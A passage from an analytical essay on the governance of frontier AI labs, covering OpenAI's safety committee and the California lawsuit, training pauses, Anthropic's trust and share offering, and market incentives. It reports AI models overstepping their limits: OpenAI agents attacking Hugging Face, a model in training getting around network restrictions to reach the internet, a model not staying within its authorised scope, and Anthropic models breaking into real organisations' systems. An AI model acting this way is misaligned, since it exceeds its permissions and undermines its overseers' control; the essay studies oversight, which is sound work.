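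OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to deal with misaligned models. He has a point about other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI disclosed only a third of the incidents. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

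Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under his 2025 memorandum with the nonprofit, so the court may never decide whether the SSC did its job. The civil penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would pay at most $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A judge could count many more violations, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

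### The training pauses

OpenAI announced on August 18 that, after the attack, it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it explains in *Path to Astra*.

The second, broader pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a summary of the company's November post on IT Home, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This is an improvement, although in July the slowest step was noticing that anything was wrong.

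Both pauses look like management's decisions. OpenAI writes in the November post, "We are pacing the development and release of our models." There is no public evidence that the SSC ordered either pause or that managers wanted to carry on. The September pause counts in management's favour, given the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI reported. But by then California had announced an investigation, and another accident would have been very bad for business.

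The pauses also led OpenAI to propose controls that would apply well before a release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that the company should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet match those industries' rigour. If the SSC had to approve each document, it would gain a say over training and testing, where the trouble in July began.

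### GPT-6 Astra reaches an unwritten level

The Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, OpenAI may not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking.

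The framework didn't specify any safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. The company had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and had last revised it in April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework also commits OpenAI to stopping development at the Critical level. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days before the designation, although that run may not have been Astra's.

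In August, as Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI paused some of the work on it. It also isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and added monitoring. On August 18 it promised to update the framework. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had met the requirement to reduce the risks sufficiently. Because nobody had defined "sufficiently", a critic would struggle to prove otherwise.

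Improvising the standard was a problem because a release rule is useful mainly when people write it before they know what they will have to give up to follow it. By August OpenAI had a nearly finished flagship model, and its managers were choosing the standard that model had to meet. They may have chosen a good one, but nobody could compare it with an earlier standard to see whether they had made it easier to meet.

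OpenAI began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities. It therefore limited what most people could do with Astra more than how many could use it, much as Anthropic did when it offered one model under two names, Mythos and Fable.

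The procedure in OpenAI's framework implies that the Safety Advisory Group recommended these limits, management approved them and the SSC oversaw the decision. But the public record attributes the designation and the release to OpenAI as a whole, and doesn't show what the SSC knew about Astra or whether it asked for changes.

In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's disclosure law and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two documents together describe the company's practices.

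OpenAI's answer is partly reasonable, since writing a document for regulators doesn't cancel a stricter one. But under California's law, OpenAI risks penalties only for breaking the newer framework, which largely covers models it has released. The older framework also covers internal deployment and commits the company to outside testing, while the newer one says only that it "may" seek outside input. So OpenAI faces no penalty under that law for breaking the commitment most relevant to unreleased models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

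### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had held the model back, and gave this as an example of needing more time to meet its safety standards.

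Of all the events of 2026, this comes closest to the case the SSC exists for. OpenAI held back a finished product over safety, although it had a launch date and competitors were selling similar products. But the record suggests that staff found the fault and management withheld the model. The committee may have asked for this in private, or managers may have expected it to object. Without evidence of either, the decision doesn't show that the nonprofit can make OpenAI's managers act cautiously, only that they can choose to.

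It's also hard to say how much OpenAI gave up. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences in GPT-6.2 Astra, which, judging by its number, is the withheld model's successor. In an internal test, attempts to extract its hidden reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. This is a large improvement in security against copying, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 stays within its authorised scope. If customers got GPT-6.2 a month or two after they would have got GPT-6.1, OpenAI lost some sales but still had a new model to sell.

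### A committee of part-time directors

In 2022 OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and the SSC could still know too little. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If a member gave the committee one eight-hour day a week and spent two hours on each of the 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to California, reading about them would take 20 weeks, not counting any time spent reviewing launches.

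The Foundation can afford technical help. Its stake in the company was worth nearly $200 billion by September, and in March the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Fifty technical experts at $1 million each would use a twentieth of that $1 billion. The restructuring agreements also require the company to give the Foundation staff and resources for free, but the contract covering this support isn't public. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive in September. Its known appointments were for grants and general operations.

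This may reflect how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, and it makes sense for the people who build the models to do most of that research. But the SSC needs enough expertise of its own to notice when the company's tests are poor, and a few hours of briefings from managers won't provide it.

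The committee also depends on people inside the company to find problems and report them. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October, claims that the company has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the one responsible for preparedness. Its source for this is a careers blog, so the exact count may be wrong.

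### Paul Christiano and the other directors

On September 9, just after Not For Private Gain finished its review, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

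In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He joined even though he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He is encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members take the problem. In his lawsuit against the Foundation, Attorney General Bonta quotes the warning about the "very near term" from Christiano, one of the Foundation's own directors.

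*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, since it came during an uproar over safety and about six weeks before a deadline in the agreements. That may be partly true, but what Christiano can do now matters more. He knows the technology well enough to question a test result, and he has publicly committed to taking the danger seriously. His resignation would be embarrassing, which gives him some influence even when he is outvoted.

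He could easily be outvoted, because he and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. To have the Foundation dismiss the company's directors for approving a dangerous launch, they would need the votes of four of the nine directors who sit on both boards. Every other member of the SSC must be one of those nine.

Several of the nine also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras while Altman and Adam D'Angelo both held shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI.

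These interests probably wouldn't decide a vote on a two-month delay, which would hardly affect a supplier with a $20 billion contract. They matter more in a vote on a long pause, when OpenAI might need far fewer chips. Under the mission-only duty, directors should ignore any shares they own in a chip maker when making a safety decision, but nobody can check whether they do. The agreements also require a majority of the company's board to be independent. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI meets this requirement under a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director in its management.

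### Outsiders inside the company

Better information could come from outside assessors. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models from within. OpenAI links the programme to the voluntary White House accord it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

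Zvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

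None of the assessors has a veto, but they could tell the SSC things that management hasn't. If the committee has to wait for the two reports Apollo plans to publish, though, it will learn of a problem at the same time as everyone else. A second assessment that Transluce and OpenAI hope to begin in early 2027 may be more useful, because it would cover how test results affect decisions to release models.

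The terms give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from a report but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. But if Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Earlier evaluators had less freedom. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

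In September Altman had promised outsiders the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by Head Topics). She adds that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If employees who aren't on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report that her manager had hidden a test result would be unlikely to use that route.

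OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a first trial, but it doesn't explain why the trial falls so far short of what Altman promised two months earlier. Zvi's most important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what the SSC most needs to know.

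Zvi also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. They had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One, Mikita Balesni, says he asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and "nobody had a good answer". The three have a grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing them. Still, employees who saw them dismissed may hesitate to speak openly to an assessor.

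### Compliance after a year

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's record against each term of the restructuring agreements. It marked many terms "presumed compliant", which often means only that it found no sign of a breach. Its most serious doubts were about whether directors consider only the mission in safety decisions and whether the company gives the nonprofit enough staff. Christiano's appointment has since met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. A coalition of Californian groups wants Bonta to go further and examine whether the Foundation's governance is independent enough, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project.

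The company's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC had used its authority, what staff and money the committee has, and how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC has given outsiders almost nothing to verify apart from Kolter's few sentences in court.

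## Other ways to bind a company to a mission

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, also wanted people without a financial stake to oversee their company, but they didn't put a nonprofit in charge. Investors own Anthropic, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of its directors.

The trust holds one special share with no economic rights, so it can't lose money when a release is delayed, as the OpenAI Foundation could. But it also receives no dividends that it could use to hire its own testers.

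### Trustees and directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Later appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, was one of the first five trustees.

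Under the published rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor managers choose them. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement, which might contain further rules, was not public in early October. Nor was a voting agreement that could limit whom the trustees may elect.

Before Anthropic offered shares to the public, its board had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four. By October the directors in those seats were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps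 resigned.

The trust's directors could outvote the others four to three when all seven seats were filled, but with one seat empty the board could split three to three. Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have settled an evenly divided vote on whether to launch a model. The trustees had the right to elect a majority, but for months they elected fewer directors than they could. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's directors seem to have outnumbered the others for just a few weeks before Kreps left.

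### What trustees must be told, and who can overrule them

The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain events, which according to loops include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. A reading of an earlier charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that the company had to give the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale of shares carrying at least half the votes. The trustees could ask their directors to object in five days, but they would struggle to find and brief new ones. Neither account mentions a duty to tell the trustees about an ordinary product launch.

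A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who worked on it (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They describe this as a safeguard for stockholders. The required supermajority grows over time so that the company's commitment becomes firmer as its technology becomes more powerful.

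Critics took this as a sign that investors were in charge. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the company had published little about the power to overrule the trustees. The charter gives the trust more protection than that title suggests. Loops found nothing in it that would let stockholders override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

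It is reasonable for stockholders to have some power over the trustees, because trustees who choose their own successors can entrench their mistakes, just as a nonprofit board can. But this power is a safeguard only if stockholders use it against bad trustees, and they are most likely to unite against the trustees when a safety decision is about to lose them a lot of money.

### What the share offering changed

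Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, the company and some existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the $81.3 billion they raised a record. Buyers and sellers were to settle the day after trading began, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*, and the shares were still trading at the end of the month, so the sale almost certainly went through.

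According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, the trust kept its main power, which is to elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors through its Class T share. The biggest change was in who controls everything else. A single Class F share, held by a company that belongs to the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so the trust and the founders together now choose the whole board.

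The founders own far less of Anthropic than they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares for each of them, or about 1.7 billion in total. Those shares were worth roughly 9% of the company at the offering price, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that issuing more shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%. The public's Class A shares have one vote each, and large business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

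Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. Public investors could therefore decide a question that deadlocked the founders, such as whether to elect a director who favoured faster releases.

The founders' new votes probably also changed who could overrule the trustees. Suppose amending the trust takes 75% of all votes, counted as they are on general matters. With only their 9%, the founders would need about 73% of everyone else's votes. With 50.1%, they need about half of the rest, and outside investors can't reach 75% without them. On these assumptions, the offering made it harder for investors to overrule the trustees and easier for the founders to do so.

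Zvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* supports this. He concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Non-founder employees get another class of shares, Class E, with votes on a few special matters. By his account, these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before the board would take Altman back. If Zvi is right, founders and staff at Anthropic could overrule the trustees by voting. A vote is much better than a walkout for everyone involved, and an employee who has pledged her shares to charity has less to gain personally from a launch, though she might still want the charity to get as much as possible. But a mission needs enforcing when the people who run a company object to it, and at Anthropic those people would then be able to overrule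 the trustees legally.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. A hostile investor would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors whom shareholders elect. Zvi expects the trust to run the company after the founders' control ends, but he expects that control to last beyond the period when Anthropic thinks the most important decisions about AI will come.

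### Board seats, not releases

The trust that Anthropic describes as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" does so only indirectly. Its trustees can elect and remove directors and give advice. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves.

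Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that Anthropic will launch a model on Friday with safeguards they think are too weak. They can ask the directors they appointed to call a board meeting, and if most of the board agrees, it can order Amodei to wait. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who will agree to a delay. The replacements would have to accept the job, understand the test results and outvote the founders' side of the board by Friday. So in practice, the trustees have to choose cautious directors long before anyone proposes a dangerous launch.

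OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can order a halt itself. OpenAI's directors may also consider only the mission when they decide about safety, but Anthropic's must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its public benefit, even on safety. A director the trust elected could therefore lawfully conclude that a small danger was worth a very large profit.

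Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed. Narasimhan has learned a lot about approving dangerous products from running a drug company, and Liddell knows government. But neither is an AI researcher, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a test was inadequate. Zvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, though the trustees could help a little by giving the vacant seat to someone who can question the company's researchers.

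There is no public record of Anthropic's trustees removing a director or opposing a launch. Perhaps they have never needed to, because the company's founders care about safety too. If so, the caution comes from the founders, and nobody knows whether the trust could keep the company cautious if the founders changed their minds.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, while it was in a dispute with the US Defense Department over military uses of its models. That commitment no longer applies if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, the company publishes plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

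Anthropic explained that it was worried about careless rivals. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while rivals raced ahead. The company also argued that careful developers who stopped would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. It had hoped its original promise would encourage other developers and governments to adopt similar rules, but few had adopted rules that would require developers to stop.

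This argument is serious, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was valuable only because it covered situations where stopping would be expensive. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic withdrew it as such a situation approached, and that other voluntary promises therefore deserve less trust. Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry. He argued that a fixed threshold sets one point at which everyone can sound the alarm, whereas under a series of overall judgements the danger might grow gradually without anyone deciding it had become too great.

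Suppose Anthropic needs five months to build safeguards for a new model and is two months ahead of its closest rival. The old rule would have made it wait five months. Under the new one, its managers have to decide whether two months is a significant lead, and whether to wait two months, five or not at all. Their decision might well be wiser than following the old rule, but they would make it knowing how much money each month of delay cost.

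As far as outsiders can see, the trust did little. The 2024 version of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees could comment on a rewrite but not block it. They also hadn't yet elected a majority of the directors, which happened only when Narasimhan joined two months later. Nobody has published what the trustees thought. A nonprofit with the power to halt releases, as OpenAI's has, might not have preserved the promise either, because that power applies to models and not to company policy.

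### Pauses after the test incidents

Anthropic did pause some work later that year. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, the first in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. At the end of August the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

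These pauses were useful and dealt with the work that had gone wrong, but Anthropic stayed in the market and launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September. There is no public evidence that the trust or the board's safety committee asked for the pauses. As at OpenAI, managers appear to have stopped work that had just embarrassed them, which is easier than stopping a product that customers are waiting for.

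On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Zvi, however, reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced later that month counts against Zvi's reading, because Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals. But six weeks is short for a company that believes it may be building the most dangerous technology in history.

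Anthropic could afford a longer pause, though falling behind its rivals would hurt it more than the expense. According to figures that Zvi quotes, it has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, most of which it would owe even if it stopped training models. But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the offering added roughly $79 billion, which together would cover more than three years of those payments even if it sold nothing.

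### What a public benefit charter enforces

Much of this matters more because the law does little to hold a public benefit corporation to its purpose. Anthropic says it created the trust because the corporate form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it.

Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance profit against the public benefit, much as the business judgment rule does. It also states that directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so someone harmed by Anthropic's model couldn't sue them for neglecting humanity.

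Only shareholders can bring that claim, and going public made this far easier. Before, they needed 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $30 billion at the offering price. Now they need only $2 million worth, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. The offering made thousands of employees millionaires, so two or three of them could meet the threshold together.

Shareholders who sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its mission would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible board could have struck the same balance between profit and the public benefit. Delaware has allowed companies to take this form since 2013, but its courts have decided hardly any such claims. Few shareholders want to pay for a lawsuit whose success would reduce their own profits. Under the same rule, an investor angry about a six-month delay could claim that the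 directors had given safety too much weight. A judge would probably defer to the board in both cases.

Investors can sue more easily if a prospectus misled them, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about its public safety claims. But any damages would go to investors who had lost money, and a company can avoid such lawsuits by promising less.

### Owners who said no or changed their minds

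Elon Musk's xAI shows how easily owners can give up the public benefit form. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 with a public benefit purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk had sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit before that May.

Nothing suggests that xAI behaved very differently before and after the change, which is a reason to doubt how much the form achieves. Delaware also made the form easier to abandon in 2020. An ordinary majority of shareholders can now turn a public benefit corporation into a conventional company, unless its charter requires a larger majority. Without such a requirement, a dominant owner can end the company's public benefit status at will.

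The leaders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking Google for more independence, according to a 2021 report in *The Wall Street Journal*. One idea was a legal structure like those that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind later merged with Google's other main AI team.

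Google's refusal is unsurprising, because it had paid for the laboratory, was covering its losses and would have been giving up control of research that might become its most valuable product. DeepMind's founders could have insisted on a separate structure before the sale, when they were still free to refuse Google's money. Anthropic created its trust's special class of stock while it was raising money from investors, who could accept the arrangement or decline to invest. A founder is better off settling the question of control before taking the money, although OpenAI did that in 2019 and its investors still got the structure changed later.

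Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls the company with no trust or nonprofit above him, so its commitment to any mission depends on what he believes. He holds a special class of shares with ten votes each, which gives him about 61% of the votes from about 13% of the shares. He could hold back a model for a year because he thought it was dangerous, and no shareholder could dismiss him. He could also replace the other directors if they all disagreed with him that a model was safe.

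Meta's shareholders also cannot demand that Zuckerberg consider the public. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should have weighed the harm its business did to other companies in a shareholder's portfolio. The court held that the directors' duty was to make Meta itself more valuable.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with those used by Zuckerberg and Musk, and with those of *The New York Times*, where a family trust elects most of the board. The *Times* is the most encouraging comparison because the family has kept control for decades while outsiders bought shares. But readers pay for the careful reporting that is the newspaper's purpose, so the family has seldom had to choose between that purpose and the newspaper's survival.

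Anthropic is better protected than Meta against one person's bad judgement. Four of the seven founders must agree before they can use their joint vote, and the trust can still elect most of the board against their wishes. But if Zvi is right that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, this protection depends on the founders' restraint, much as Meta's depends on Zuckerberg's.

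In this table, the rule is the company's own safety framework, and the last column covers only lawsuits to enforce a mission.

| Company | Who appoints the board | Who can stop a release | Who can change the rule | Who can sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | The company | Two attorneys general, and shareholders with enough stock |
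| Anthropic | The trust elects most directors and the founders elect the rest | Management or the board; the trust only by replacing directors | The company | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock |
| xAI | Musk, as controlling owner | Management or Musk | The company | Nobody, since it dropped its public benefit status |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | Google | Nobody |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Management or Zuckerberg | The company | Nobody |

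## Control by the market

Google and Meta have no trust or foundation above them, but they can still lose money if they release a dangerous model. Under market control, the risk of such losses influences a developer's release decisions. Customers can leave, investors can sell their shares, insurers can refuse cover, rivals can offer something safer, and courts can make the developer pay for the harm it causes. Courts are part of the state, but damages work like a price because the developer can still release the model if it is willing to pay them. A court order forbidding a release is closer to government control.

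The best argument for market control is that nobody knows enough to decide for everyone. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among its members, so no central planner could collect it. A hospital pharmacist knows which dosage errors would kill a patient, and a bank's fraud team knows which weaknesses a thief would look for. The hospital and the bank can each test a model on their own work and reject it if it fails, while a games studio that has neither concern can still buy it.

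Markets also correct many mistakes quickly. A programmer whose coding agent deletes her files can switch to a competitor the same afternoon, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a bad rule. And if one developer is too timid to sell a useful medical model, another can sell it, but a regulator's refusal would bind them all.

A good reputation also gives a developer something to lose. Suppose customers who trust a developer bring it $2 billion of profit a month, and skipping a safety test would save it $300 million. If those customers found out, they would stay away for six months, costing the developer $12 billion. It should therefore run the test if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 2.5%, even if no official checks. But this incentive works only if customers care about what the test would have found.

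### Customers and strangers

Customers usually care much less about failures that hurt strangers than about failures that hurt them. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. There was little sign that customers and business partners had punished them too.

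The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether customers punish AI companies for safety failures. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue still rose by about 50%, to $10 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026), and Anthropic's rose by 47%, to $17 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, but if customers punished either company, the effect was too small to see in its revenue.

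Business customers can protect themselves by contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses however large. Such promises make a developer consider its customers' losses, but they don't protect outsiders, such as a patient whose hospital is hacked. Customers may even push developers to be less cautious. If a filter keeps blocking a security engineer's legitimate requests, the engineer has a reason to move to a less restrictive rival.

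### What investors reward

Investors have more reason than customers to study a developer's risks, and a company that sells shares to the American public has to describe them. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An analyst named Rolfes described rogue AI as an operational risk that could reach investors as legal liability and tighter regulation, in an interview published by Morningstar, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. That is a sensible way to value a share, but it means investors care about harm to outsiders mainly when the company is likely to have to pay for it.

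Investors wanted the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic reportedly received orders for about six times as many shares as it had to sell, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the company priced the shares above its planned range and that they closed 17% above that price on the first day, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows. The offer price still valued the company below the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Fear of an accident may explain some of that gap, but so may ordinary doubts about the price.

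Investors also reward speed. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a while, but shareholders expect sales to cover the bills. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Microsoft and Alphabet also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. These companies make or supply the chips and computing power that AI developers use, so a long pause could hurt them both as shareholders and as suppliers.

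An index fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from a global disaster than its stake in one developer, so it has a financial reason to want caution. But it would have to know which release was dangerous and persuade directors to act. The Delaware ruling on Meta lets directors ignore how their decisions affect a shareholder's other investments.

### What rivals do to each other

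Competition raises safety standards when buyers can compare them. Car makers advertise good crash-test results because buyers understand and trust the tests. AI buyers have no equivalent test for how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen, so developers compete mostly on ability and price. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business from Anthropic. The company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. A company in that position can still pay for safety research, but delaying a release by two months might lose the customers it has just spent heavily to attract.

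Developers also share a reputation, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. Suppose a scandal would cost the industry $50 billion, but the company responsible would bear only $10 billion. That company would have too little reason to prevent it. Because rivals would bear the rest, developers have a reason to watch one another, and the promises by Amodei and Altman to admit outside evaluators may partly reflect this. But each company would still prefer the others to do the expensive work.

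### How damages work, and when they don't

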